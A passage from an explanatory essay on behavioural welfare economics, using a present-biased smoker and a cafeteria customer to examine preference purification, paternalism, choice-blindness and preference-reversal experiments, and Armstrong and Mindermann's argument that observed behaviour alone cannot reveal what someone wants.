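- The day before, the pleasure and the cost both lay in the future, so she halved both. The pack scored 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, and she planned not to smoke.

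Ordinary impatience would not have made her change her mind. If she had no present bias but halved the value of anything for each day she had to wait, the pack would still score 6 − 5 = 1 this evening. The day before, when the pleasure was one day away and the harm two days away, it would have scored 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. She would have planned to smoke and then smoked. The woman in Becker and Murphy's model likewise carries out her plans because she discounts each year by the same proportion.

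Some experimental evidence supports the pattern. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* describe a study in which McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007) offered juice to very thirsty people. Given a choice between some juice now and twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the juice now. When both options were delayed by another twenty minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount. The extra wait for the larger amount was five minutes in both cases, so a fixed rate of impatience can't easily explain the difference.

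It might take little to change what the smoker does. Each pack leaves her 4 units worse off when both days count fully, yet any extra immediate burden above 1 unit, such as a tax or a long walk to the shop, would stop her.

#### Which self speaks for her

Many economists would say that the smoker's plan is what she really wants and that the purchase is a lapse. They often judge her welfare by the "long-run criterion", which sets *β* to 1 and leaves everything else unchanged. The pack then scores 6 − 10 = −4, so by this criterion smoking is a mistake.

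Her choices don't show whether her plan or her purchase is the better guide to her interests, because she would behave the same way in either case. Bernheim and Rangel give an argument for each. The plan may be the better guide because she makes it before temptation can affect her. But the purchase may be the better guide because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly beforehand.

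Letting the smoker choose which of her choices should count doesn't settle the matter, because she would have to choose before the evening, away from the cigarettes, just as she did when she made the plan. Someone who doubts the plan has the same reason to doubt this second choice. The same problem applies to Caplan's imaginary button for removing a craving, if the drinker presses it while sober, and to a contract in which the smoker agrees in advance to pay a fine if she smokes.

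Bernheim and Rangel argue that we don't know which side the woman would take the next day, when she still has to bear the consequences, so her view then can't break the tie. Because nobody can choose the past, no choice she makes could reveal how much she cares about yesterday's pleasure.

Harsanyi would trust a person's careful reflection to show what he really prefers. If a drug user thinks carefully about the facts, decides he would be better off without the drug, and shows he means it by seeking medical help, Harsanyi accepts this as his real preference, even if he keeps giving in to the urge. If the user thinks just as carefully and decides to continue, Harsanyi accepts that too. He expects most dying patients to want their painkillers even if they might become addicted, but he mentions Freud, who refused strong ones in his last illness so that he could think clearly. Harsanyi's view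 fits the idea of considered interests well, but he has to assume that a person's calm judgement deserves more authority than her judgement in the moment, and he can't derive that from what she chooses.

### Preference purification

An observer who can identify an error in someone's reasoning can try to work out what that person would have chosen without it, and treat that as what the person really wants. Infante and colleagues call this approach "preference purification", a name they took from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who wrote in 2012 of taking steps to "purify" people's preferences of mistake and distortion.

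Sunstein and Thaler give the best-known statement of the standard for judging a choice mistaken. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they call a decision inferior if the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

The method gives different results for the smokers in this report. Beth would quit if she knew the true risk, so her purified preference is to quit. Ann already knows the true risk and enjoys smoking more than she fears the illness, so purification doesn't change her preference. The present-biased smoker quits if we set *β* to 1. Carol's case is harder because she keeps smoking to avoid withdrawal, and an observer has to decide whether withdrawal is a genuine harm that should be counted or a lapse of self-control that should be excluded.

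Economists have proposed ways to do this with real data. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Kőszegi and Rabin that infers a person's beliefs from the bets he accepts, assuming he prefers more money to less. If Beth bet as though one smoker in twenty would fall ill when the records showed one in five, an economist could identify her false belief and recalculate her choice using the right number.

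Another method, by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, is for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical health risks, but her answers were inconsistent. The doctor uses the answers to estimate how far she distorts probabilities and how much more heavily she weighs losses than gains. He then replaces both estimates with the values that standard decision theory treats as unbiased, and works out which treatment she would have wanted.

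A doctor can easily defend correcting a patient's estimate of a probability, but correcting the weight she puts on losses is much more doubtful. She may dread losing her sight far more than she would value an equal improvement, and may still feel that way after a year's thought. If the doctor treats this dread as a bias and corrects for it, he may also discount something she cares about.

Hausman uses purification more cautiously than Sunstein and Thaler. He defines a preference as a person's overall ranking of the options once she has considered everything she thinks relevant. But in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), he denies that getting what she prefers is what makes her life go well, even when her preferences are informed and rational. He treats preferences as evidence of welfare, because a self-interested and well-informed person usually has a good idea of what will benefit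 her. An economist can therefore learn something about her welfare from her choices. Errors such as overconfidence, inattention and short-sightedness make this evidence less reliable, and purification is a way to improve it.

This makes it easier to explain why an observer should correct an error. If welfare were just the satisfaction of actual preferences, Ron would be better off with the useless medicine. But both versions depend on there being a fact about what the person would choose without the errors, and Infante and colleagues argue that often there is no such fact.

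### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid guessing at what lies behind people's choices. They first separate the options, such as an apple and a chocolate bar, from the conditions in which someone chooses between them. The conditions include the time of day, the order of the menu, and which option the person gets if she does nothing. These can affect her choice, but an adviser treats them as irrelevant to how good the options are for her.

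They then count one option as better than another only if she never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If she sometimes picks each over the other, they leave the two unranked.

Their rule is attractive because its verdicts can't go round in a circle. Take the smoker who chose cigarettes over a vape, a vape over gum, and gum over cigarettes. For all three verdicts to stand, she must never take the vape when cigarettes are available, the gum when the vape is available, or the cigarettes when gum is available. If all three were on the counter, she could take nothing, but we assume that she takes something. If she takes the cigarettes, she has chosen them with gum available, so gum no longer counts as better than cigarettes and the circle is broken. A trader therefore couldn't use these verdicts as a money pump.

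The price is that the rule often gives no answer. Suppose the present-biased smoker can also have a single cigarette, which gives her 4 units of pleasure today and costs her 5 tomorrow. The same sums as before give these scores:

| What she smokes this evening | Score the day before | Score this evening |
|---|---|---|
| A pack | −2 | 1 |
| One cigarette | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

She chooses one cigarette over a pack both the day before and in the evening, so Bernheim and Rangel can say that one cigarette is better for her. But she chooses smoking nothing over both other options the day before, and either of them over smoking nothing in the evening. The rule therefore settles only one of the three comparisons, and an adviser could tell her that one cigarette is better than a pack but not whether to smoke at all.

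The same thing happens with choices unrelated to addiction. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen (1998) let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they decided in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. A worker who would pick an apple after lunch and a chocolate bar at the end of the afternoon has chosen each over the other, so the rule doesn't rank either above the other. Bernheim and Rangel also imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, whatever it is, but buys nothing when there are thirty. They allow that both the jam and nothing could be best for him.

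Present bias weakens the rule most when consequences take a long time to arrive. If the rule takes account of every way of arranging a person's decisions, including long series of daily ones, a future benefit must be large enough to count even after present bias shrinks it again each day. Bernheim and Rangel say that with a *β* of 0.95, the rule might settle questions about short delays but not about retirement. This is because applying that factor every day for a year would shrink a benefit to less than a hundred-millionth of its value. Many of the worst effects of smoking take decades to appear, so the rule would settle very little about smoking.

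#### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel's rule never overrules a choice that it counts, so it can't identify mistakes on its own. To identify them, Bernheim and Rangel let an adviser discard choices made in "suspect" conditions, where the person misunderstood her options, for example by overlooking some, forgetting important facts or wrongly predicting what would follow. They define a mistake as a choice made in suspect conditions that conflicts with the choices she makes in better ones.

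For example, a man chooses one option when he hears a description of both, and the other when he has to read part of the description. We should trust the first choice if we learn that he had to read in a dark room, that an eye doctor has certified him blind, or that a scan shows damage to the part of his brain that processes vision. The adviser uses medical evidence to decide which choices to trust, but still relies on the man's own choices to decide what is good for him.

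In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel extended this reasoning to drug addiction. They argued that repeated use damages the brain system that learns to predict rewards, so that it predicts wrongly when the user encounters something associated with the drug. On this account, the smoker's choice at the shop counter rests on a bad forecast, and an adviser should rely on what she chooses elsewhere.

If the adviser discards the evening column in the table, the ranking is complete, with not smoking first, one cigarette second and a pack last. If he discards the other column, one cigarette comes first and not smoking comes last. Whether she should smoke therefore depends on which choices he treats as suspect. Evidence from brain science makes that decision less arbitrary, but it is more open to dispute than the evidence about the dark room, because people disagree about whether a craving misleads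 the smoker about how much she will enjoy a cigarette or makes her enjoy it more. Even in the snack example, it isn't obvious that hunger distorts the choice. If the snack will arrive in the late afternoon, a hungry worker may predict what he will want better than a full one does.

Bernheim and Rangel admit that people will sometimes have to label the conditions under which a choice was made as suspect without hard evidence. They suggest that anyone who disagrees should put the discarded choices back into the analysis and see whether the conclusion changes. This at least makes the judgement visible, whereas an economist who sets *β* to 1 can easily hide it in the calculations.

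### The charge of paternalism

Sunstein and Thaler accept the word "paternalism" but deny that it describes anything sinister, though critics say that an economist who corrects other people's choices is only imposing his own. They imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could put first what she thinks is best for them, arrange the food at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. She could also try to give them what they would choose on their own, but what they would choose depends on the order she picks. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that some influence is unavoidable and that she may as well use it to help. She forces nobody, since customers can still skip the fruit and take the cake.

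This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a cafeteria can have no order at all. But it doesn't show that officials should look for more choices to influence, or that they know what is best for people. It is also hard to reconcile with the promise to make people better off by their own judgement, because Sunstein and Thaler say customers often have no firm preference until they see the counter.

People who believe that mistakes are widespread can still support different policies. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein describes three groups who interpret the same research differently. He and Thaler favour "nudges" such as warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment in pension plans, which people can ignore or refuse. Others, including the philosopher Sarah Conly, think nudges are too timid, and that if people are ruining their lives by mistake, a government should sometimes ban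 the thing that harms them. The third group argues that what looks like present bias may be a real preference, such as a liking for brownies, that officials make mistakes too, and that people learn from their own errors. Some in this group would rather teach people to understand statistics than steer their choices.

Hausman does not fit exactly into any of these groups. He thinks purified preferences help economists measure welfare. But in work with Brynn Welch, he objects to nudges that exploit people's psychological weaknesses, because such nudges reduce people's control over their own decisions. He and Welch prefer rational persuasion. On their view, a doctor who knows Beth has the wrong figure should tell her the right one.

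A more careful defence of correction separates people's ends from the means they choose. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, uses this distinction to defend Bernheim and Rangel's method. She takes people's interests to depend on their basic desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. If people misunderstand the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, they may choose a bad means to their own ends, and an economist can disregard that choice without questioning the ends. When people's choices conflict and they have misunderstood nothing, Thoma says we shouldn't call any of those choices a mistake, because their desires may be too imprecise to rank the options.

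This works well for Ron and the energy customer, and for Beth if she could have known the true risk. It works much less well for the smoker with present bias, who understands the pleasure and the harm. Bernheim and Rangel argue that craving distorts her forecast, but if it doesn't, she has misunderstood nothing, and on Thoma's account it may be indeterminate whether smoking is better for her.

Thoma also concedes that correcting people's means is still paternalism. Many liberals respect a person's ends even when they think she is wrong about what is good for her. They need a reason to respect her less when she is wrong about how to achieve those ends. One possible reason is that Ron would welcome the correction, but that supports telling him about medicine A more than slipping it into his drip.

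### Whether irrational preferences should count

In *Should Irrational Preferences Count?*, the economist David Friedman raises a doubt that goes beyond policy. Economists usually judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies the values people already have, but some of those values look irrational. People ask more for something they own, for instance, than they would pay to get it. Infante and colleagues report an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12.

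Friedman suspects that evolution produced this attachment to possessions. In a world without police or courts, people who fought hard for what they already had were more likely to keep it, much as animals defend their territory. If he is right, the attachment exists because it helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it does us any good. Friedman asks whether economists should still respect it, and says he is tempted to answer "obviously yes".

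He then gives a reason to hesitate. Suppose you see A put cyanide in B's wine while B is looking away. You ask B whether he wants to drink what is in the glass, and he says yes. It would be absurd to conclude from his preference that drinking it is good for him.

The example shows that not every actual preference deserves respect. But B is like Ron. He wants wine, not cyanide, and would put down the glass as soon as you told him what was in it. The mug's owner, by contrast, may not be wrong about anything. You could explain Friedman's theory to her in full, and she might still want $7. The origin of her attachment doesn't discredit it either, since evolution presumably also explains much of why parents love their children, and few people would ignore that love when working out what is good for a parent.

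The cyanide example shows that false beliefs can disqualify a preference, but it doesn't answer Friedman's question about irrational preferences. Beth is in B's position, so an observer can tell her about the risk and see what she does. The smoker with present bias already knows the risk. To call her purchase a mistake, an observer needs some reason to think that the craving isn't part of what she wants for her life. The best place to look for that reason is in what she says and does when she isn't craving a cigarette.

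## The view that there is often no settled preference to find

What the smoker says and does between cravings can reveal her settled preference only if she has one. Caplan infers her preference from her purchases, and behavioural economists try to recover it by correcting for her errors. Both assume that she already ranks the options and that the difficulty is finding out how she ranks them. Many psychologists doubt this and think that people often have only a constructed preference, which they form while choosing.

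A man who gives his date of birth remembers it. If someone asks what he would pay for a cordless keyboard, he probably has no figure in memory and must come up with one. That figure may depend on what he was thinking about a moment earlier.

### Experiments on how people form preferences

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same ($3.95 and $3.94). The students later put a price on each bet separately. Of the 173 students, 127 gave the riskier bet the higher price every time they had chosen the safer one.

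Someone who puts a higher price on one bet but prefers to play another can lose money. In an invented example, a student values a riskier bet at $6 and a safer one at $4, but would rather play the safer one. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for $6, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $4. The student would then be $2 poorer and have no bet.

The usual explanation is that people attend mostly to the chance of winning when they choose, and mostly to the size of the prize when they name a price, since prizes and prices are both in dollars. Neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the wrong way to find out what someone wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, ask how anyone could tell which of these mental operations, if either, produces the true preference.

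Some economists hoped to discredit this result. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with real money, in case the students hadn't been taking it seriously. Students playing for money put a higher price on the riskier bet in about 70% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one, compared with 56% for students who had nothing at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Reversals become rarer when a trader repeatedly takes money from the people who make them, but the basic result is about as well established as any in the psychology of choice.

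The evidence on prices is weaker. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay for it. They knew they might have to buy what they bid on. On average, students with digits in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

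Yet almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. They seem to have had a settled view of which was better, but not of what either was worth in money. Ariely and his co-authors called this "coherent arbitrariness".

Other researchers have struggled to get effects this large. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that the same technique had a very weak effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods and none on what they would pay for lotteries. A later analysis that pooled dozens of experiments found a moderate effect. Irrelevant numbers probably do influence what people will pay, but are unlikely to triple it.

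In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. In three of every fifteen trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, or about 26% if we include those who later said they had suspected something. Many gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected. One praised the woman's earrings, although the woman in the photograph first chosen wore none.

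Hall and Johansson later ran a similar experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In another study, people who saw the same faces again tended to pick the one they wrongly believed they had picked before. Other researchers have also produced this effect, which Johansson and Hall call choice blindness, though the share of people who notice the swaps varies a great deal.

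Choice blindness is better evidence that people invent reasons for their choices than that they have no preferences. A participant may have slightly preferred the face they chose and then forgotten which one it was, and the choice had little consequence. Participants would presumably notice the switch if the photographs showed their own children.

People seem to make up some of their preferences as they go, especially when they have to put a number on something unfamiliar. But a smoker has had thousands of chances to find out what cigarettes are like. Extending the view to her requires evidence that people can lack settled preferences even about familiar choices.

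### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues try to show this with an example about cake and fruit. Joe goes to Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. He would even pay slightly more for it. The director wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's purified preference.

This helps only if that preference doesn't depend on how she arranges the counter. If it were for cake when the cake is in front and for fruit when the fruit is in front, she couldn't use it to decide which to put in front.

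The purified preference also has to express Joe's own judgement. If the director only wanted to know which food was healthier, she could look it up without considering Joe's preferences. An economist can rank energy tariffs by price, but no similar ranking of cake and fruit is both independent of Joe and clearly his own.

Joe must therefore be capable of some kind of reasoning that, when free of error, ranks cake and fruit the same way wherever they are placed. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has said what this reasoning is. Psychologists can explain Joe's choices without it. He pays more attention to whatever is in front of him, so its good points count for more. This explains the days he takes cake and the days he takes fruit equally well, and calling one pattern of attention correct and the other an error adds nothing to the explanation.

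They conclude that economists who purify preferences treat Joe as if he had a perfectly rational agent inside him, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its instructions. They argue that the method works only if people are like this, and that we have no general reason to think they are. They don't accuse anyone of believing it literally.

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. Infante and colleagues argue that slow thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when fast thinking gets stuck, so it may be unable to rank everything by itself. This is their reply to the suggestion that slow thinking is the inner agent that knows what Joe really wants.

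They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory, and access to every published fact. He is otherwise the same as Joe, including in his feelings. Would he choose the same food wherever the director put it?

He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and what it would do to his arteries. But suppose this doesn't settle how much pleasure is worth how much health, and he has no formula for trading one against the other. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues think he would break no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. If they are right, a person could choose differently when the food is arranged differently without making a mistake.

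Even if a fully rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner, an imaginary superhuman, could meet that requirement by making one up and sticking to it. This wouldn't help the director find out what Joe prefers, because the ranking would be arbitrary and not one that Joe already had.

This is a strong argument against assuming that purified preferences always exist. It doesn't show that they never do, because it assumes that Joe's wishes leave the matter open. Infante and colleagues would also let economists adjust inconsistent choices to fit a model, much as a researcher mapping unemployment has to assign one address to someone with two homes. They object only when the economist claims to have discovered what the person truly wants.

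### Can purification do without the inner agent?

In passages that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sunstein defends the ordinary view that people have preferences before they choose, and that bias or ignorance can stop them from acting on those preferences. He calls this view "psychologically fine", and Sugden answers that it is "psychologically ungrounded". Neither remark settles much, but Sugden is right that anyone who relies on such hidden preferences should give some evidence for them.

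Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that Joe would rather have the fruit, and denies that he needs an inner agent to show it.

Infante and colleagues respond by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health and his looks, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. At the cafeteria he weighs all this up and takes the cake. Later, no longer hungry, he sees his waistline in a mirror and regrets the cake. But if he had left his money at home and had to settle for the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that too. As with the smoker, asking him which mood represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on his mood.

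The Joe that Infante and colleagues describe is coherent, but he differs from Hausman's Joe, who regrets the cake and never regrets the fruit. If a man says the same thing at breakfast, at work, in front of the mirror and the day after, and disagrees only when cake is within reach, an observer has decent evidence of what he wants. The observer doesn't need a theory of an inner agent to notice this, but does need to assume that a view Joe holds in many situations deserves more weight than one he holds in a single tempting situation. Infante and colleagues could fairly ask the observer to defend that assumption.

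The smoker is closer to Hausman's Joe. Even Infante and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having a far-sighted system in conflict with an automatic one. They are much more doubtful about using such models for everyday inconsistencies. So their critique weakens claims about snacks and coffee mugs more than claims about people who keep trying to quit.

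Another reply treats purified preferences as an ideal. On this view, they are the preferences Joe would have if his attitudes were changed just enough to make them consistent, whether or not any part of him already has those preferences. If he intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake, his attitudes conflict. Replacing the intention to choose cake with an intention to choose fruit makes them consistent.

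But Joe could also remove it by giving up on staying healthy, which is only one change too. Defenders of this approach can break the tie by pointing out, correctly, that health is usually good for people, but then they are relying on a general belief about what is good for people rather than on Joe's own preference.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, thinks that an ideal is a more plausible reading of purification than an inner agent, but argues that it fails for people whose wishes are vague. She is willing to grant that rationality requires everyone to have complete and consistent preferences. It doesn't follow that there is one particular set of preferences each person ought to have. One of her examples is a choice between three flats:

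| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

A woman choosing a flat might compare two at a time and take the one that is better on more of three counts: size, commute and closeness to nature. She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Her preferences form a circle, so an estate agent could keep charging her a fee to move from one flat to the next.

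She has a good reason to settle on a ranking and stop paying fees. But if she has never decided how many minutes on a train a bigger kitchen is worth, her wishes don't determine which ranking to settle on. There may be a range of sizes for D over which her wishes don't decide between C and D. This is different from being indifferent, because if she were indifferent between them, one extra square metre would be enough to make D better.

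An economist who measures a person's welfare precisely before that person has settled on a ranking of the options has made part of the decision for them. Thoma suspects that economists then tend to bring in their own values without saying so, such as a preference for the healthier snack. She would rather they used a method that leaves some options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel's does, or said openly that they were applying their own standard.

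Economists can also accept that some true preferences change with the context and still correct some choices. In *Permissible preference purification*, Abrahamson (2024) argues that they should find the source of a particular inconsistency before deciding whether they may correct it. If Joe takes the cake because a pillar hides the fruit, a sign would correct a mistake, but if he sees both and would be happy with either, there is nothing to correct. This seems the right response to the critique, though it makes the economist's job much slower because the record of Joe's purchase is the same in both cases.

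### The impossibility result

Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev gave the problem a more formal shape in a 2022 paper, *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, whose subtitle promises "an impossibility result". Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, set out the four assumptions behind it. Applied to Joe, they are:

1. Cake can be better for Joe than fruit only if he would choose it over fruit in at least one context. If he chooses it in every context, it is better for him.
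2. Joe makes the same choices in every context.
3. What is better for Joe is the same in every context.
4. In each context, whatever Joe chooses is better for him there.

If the first two are true, the other two follow. Suppose Joe always takes the fruit, wherever it is placed. Then the fruit is better for him in every position, and he always chooses the better option. Traditional economics could therefore accept all four without asking which mattered most.

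But the real Joe takes whatever is in front, so he breaks the second assumption. The fourth assumption then implies that cake is better for him when cake is in front and fruit is better for him when fruit is in front. The third implies that one of them is better for him regardless of which is in front. An economist can't accept both assumptions, and she can't use the first to decide between cake and fruit, because Joe has chosen each of them in some context.

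Someone who wants to purify Joe's preferences has to keep the third assumption and drop the fourth. She then knows that one of the two foods is better for him everywhere, but she cannot tell which from his choices.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude only that there might be no *general* method for inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices. An economist with further evidence, for example that Joe thought the cake was sugar-free, can still say which choice to ignore. The impossibility result also gives her no reason to accept the third assumption, which may be false for Joe.

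### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden's conclusion is more radical. He thinks that if people often have no stable preferences, economists should stop trying to satisfy preferences and instead ask what people have the opportunity to get. He proposed this "opportunity criterion" in 2004. Roughly, it is good for people to be able to get whatever they might want and be willing to pay for, even if they want different things on different days.

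Infante and colleagues recommend the idea partly because it changes whom the economist advises. Most welfare economists imagine advising a kindly planner who wants to know what is good for everyone. Sugden would rather address the citizens and think of public officials as their agents. A woman who knows that her choices depend on her mood may still want officials to respect them. Sugden pictures her as a responsible person who treats her past, present and future choices as her own, including those she now regrets.

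Removing the cake from the cafeteria would take an opportunity away from Joe, but moving it to the back would not, provided he can still see and reach it. The director can therefore stop worrying about what Joe really prefers, which is a great advantage when the choice is between two snacks.

The standard of opportunity looks less attractive when a seller exploits people whose preferences shift. The smoker in the earlier example paid the shopkeeper thirty cents for three swaps and left with the pack she brought in. She could have refused every swap and left with her cigarettes and all her money, so it is hard to see what the shopkeeper did wrong by that standard.

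The criterion does support some complaints against sellers. A company that lets people subscribe with one click but makes them telephone during office hours to cancel has made it harder for them to leave. A swindler who sells shares in a mine that doesn't exist never gave his victim the opportunity she thought she was buying. But the criterion doesn't support a complaint against a shop that learns the smoker's resolve is weakest at six o'clock and sends her an honest offer at that time every evening. The shop has removed none of her options and, if anything, has added one.

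Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, make a similar objection. They think Sugden has no clear way to distinguish a baker who puts her best cakes in the window, which seems harmless, from a supermarket that releases a scent to change its customers' moods, which seems manipulative. They suggest trusting a person's choice only if she knows about the irrelevant things influencing it. This would cast doubt on purchases that depend on a scent the customer hasn't noticed.

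But the smoker knows all about her craving, so knowledge isn't enough. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev accept this, and add that a person should also be content for the influence to affect her. That seems right, but it brings back the difficulty about Joe and the mirror, since the smoker may be content at six o'clock and not the next morning.

A simpler objection to the shopkeeper's swaps is that they leave the smoker with the same cigarettes and thirty cents less. Her preferences among cigarettes, vapes and gum may be unsettled, but she would still rather have the cigarettes and thirty cents than the cigarettes alone, so she is worse off by a standard she never abandons. The same is true of the student who paid $6 for a bet and ended up with $4 and no bet.

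The evening offer is harder to condemn. The smoker pays a fair price for cigarettes she wants at the time, so by at least one of her own standards she hasn't lost anything. Anyone who objects to the sale has to explain why her morning preference should count for more than her evening one.

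## Why behaviour alone does not show what someone wants

Watching the smoker for longer can't, by itself, show whether her morning preference or her evening one should count. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer with a perfect record of her behaviour couldn't work out what she wants without assuming something about how well she pursues it.

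The proof was written about computers that learn what people want by watching them, but it doesn't depend on the observer being a computer, so it applies equally to her doctor, the shopkeeper and Bryan Caplan.

### One record, many explanations

The proof uses three terms. The smoker's *policy*, π, lists what she would do in every situation, including those that never come up. Her *reward function*, *R*, scores every action in every situation by how much she wants it. Her *planner*, *p*, is the rule that turns those scores into a policy, so *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all her good sense and biases.

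An observer sees π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to make 12 and having to work out both numbers.

Suppose the smoker tells her doctor that she wants to quit, buys a pack in the evening, and would drop her cigarettes if someone pointed a gun at her. Here are three explanations:

- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Each of these actions scores 1, every alternative scores 0, and she always picks the highest score.
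- She is perfectly self-defeating. Each of these actions scores −1, every alternative scores 0, and she always picks the lowest score. In the evening she longs to walk past the shop, so she goes in.
- She wants nothing. Every action scores 0, and she acts by reflex.

All three explanations fit everything she does. The reflex explanation also proves more generally that, for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. A planner that works by reflex ignores the scores, so an observer can put in any scores. She could want above all to be an opera singer, and her behaviour would be the same.

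The rational explanation, which is close to Caplan's, also accounts for her telling the doctor that she wanted to quit. On this view, she chose to say so, perhaps to avoid a lecture. Asking her therefore doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and an observer has to judge how honest she is and how well she knows herself before learning anything from it.

More experiments don't solve the problem either, because the observer in the proof already knows what the person would do in all of them. This makes it worse than an older problem that economists know well. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even if we assume that the person is rational. Suppose a woman buys cigarettes on 80% of evenings. An economist can score buying at log 0.8, or about −0.22, and not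 buying at log 0.2, or about −1.61. In the standard model these scores fit her behaviour perfectly, but they only restate how often she buys.

They also imply that she would smoke exactly as much if cigarettes were harmless, so the economist can catch the error by changing her circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching a rational person in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover her rewards, apart from a constant. But this method fails if we don't assume she is rational. If she smokes more when cigarettes are harmless, she may care about her health, or she may have a bias that harmless cigarettes trigger.

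Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that an adviser who knows nothing about what someone wants can never guarantee an average loss smaller than half the worst possible loss. Suppose she scores having cigarettes at 1 and not having them at −1, or the other way round, and the adviser has no idea which. If he guesses wrong, she ends up 2 units worse off than she could have been. If he tosses a coin, she loses 1 unit on average, whichever she prefers.

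They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". An observer who calls one of the smoker's choices a mistake is holding her to a standard that her behaviour doesn't supply, even though what she wants is presumably a fact about her.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The self-defeating smoker seems an absurd explanation. Scientists can always invent absurd explanations that fit their data, and they reject them in favour of simpler ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity would pick out the sensible explanation here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out.

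Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the smoker's whole policy is a million characters long. Any explanation made of a planner and a reward function also reproduces her policy, once a short instruction applies the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than a million characters, or it would give us a shorter program for the policy. But each of the three explanations above adds only a line or two to the policy's program, such as "score whatever the policy does at 1 and everything else at 0, then pick the highest score", so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be.

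A second argument starts from whatever explanation a sensible doctor would give, such as that the smoker wants healthy lungs but gives too much weight to the present. Another explanation reverses the sign of everything she wants, and has the planner, which turns her wants into actions, reverse all the signs again before it does anything else. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is the same, but on this explanation she wants diseased lungs. The two explanations differ in length by only a few characters.

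Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express operations like these briefly. Without this condition, someone could rig a language so that a single character stood for the doctor's explanation, making it the simplest. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary ones seem to qualify. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch an argument that the problem remains if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

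Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, but don't prove, that the doctor's explanation is much more complex than the silly ones. Her explanation has to specify which of the smoker's choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. In the experiment with social security digits, for instance, a full explanation has to include how much the digits influenced each student's bid for each product. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when a psychologist argues with them. So the policy alone doesn't seem to settle these matters, and the explanation needs extra lines for whatever the policy doesn't settle. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, but they admit that this isn't proof.

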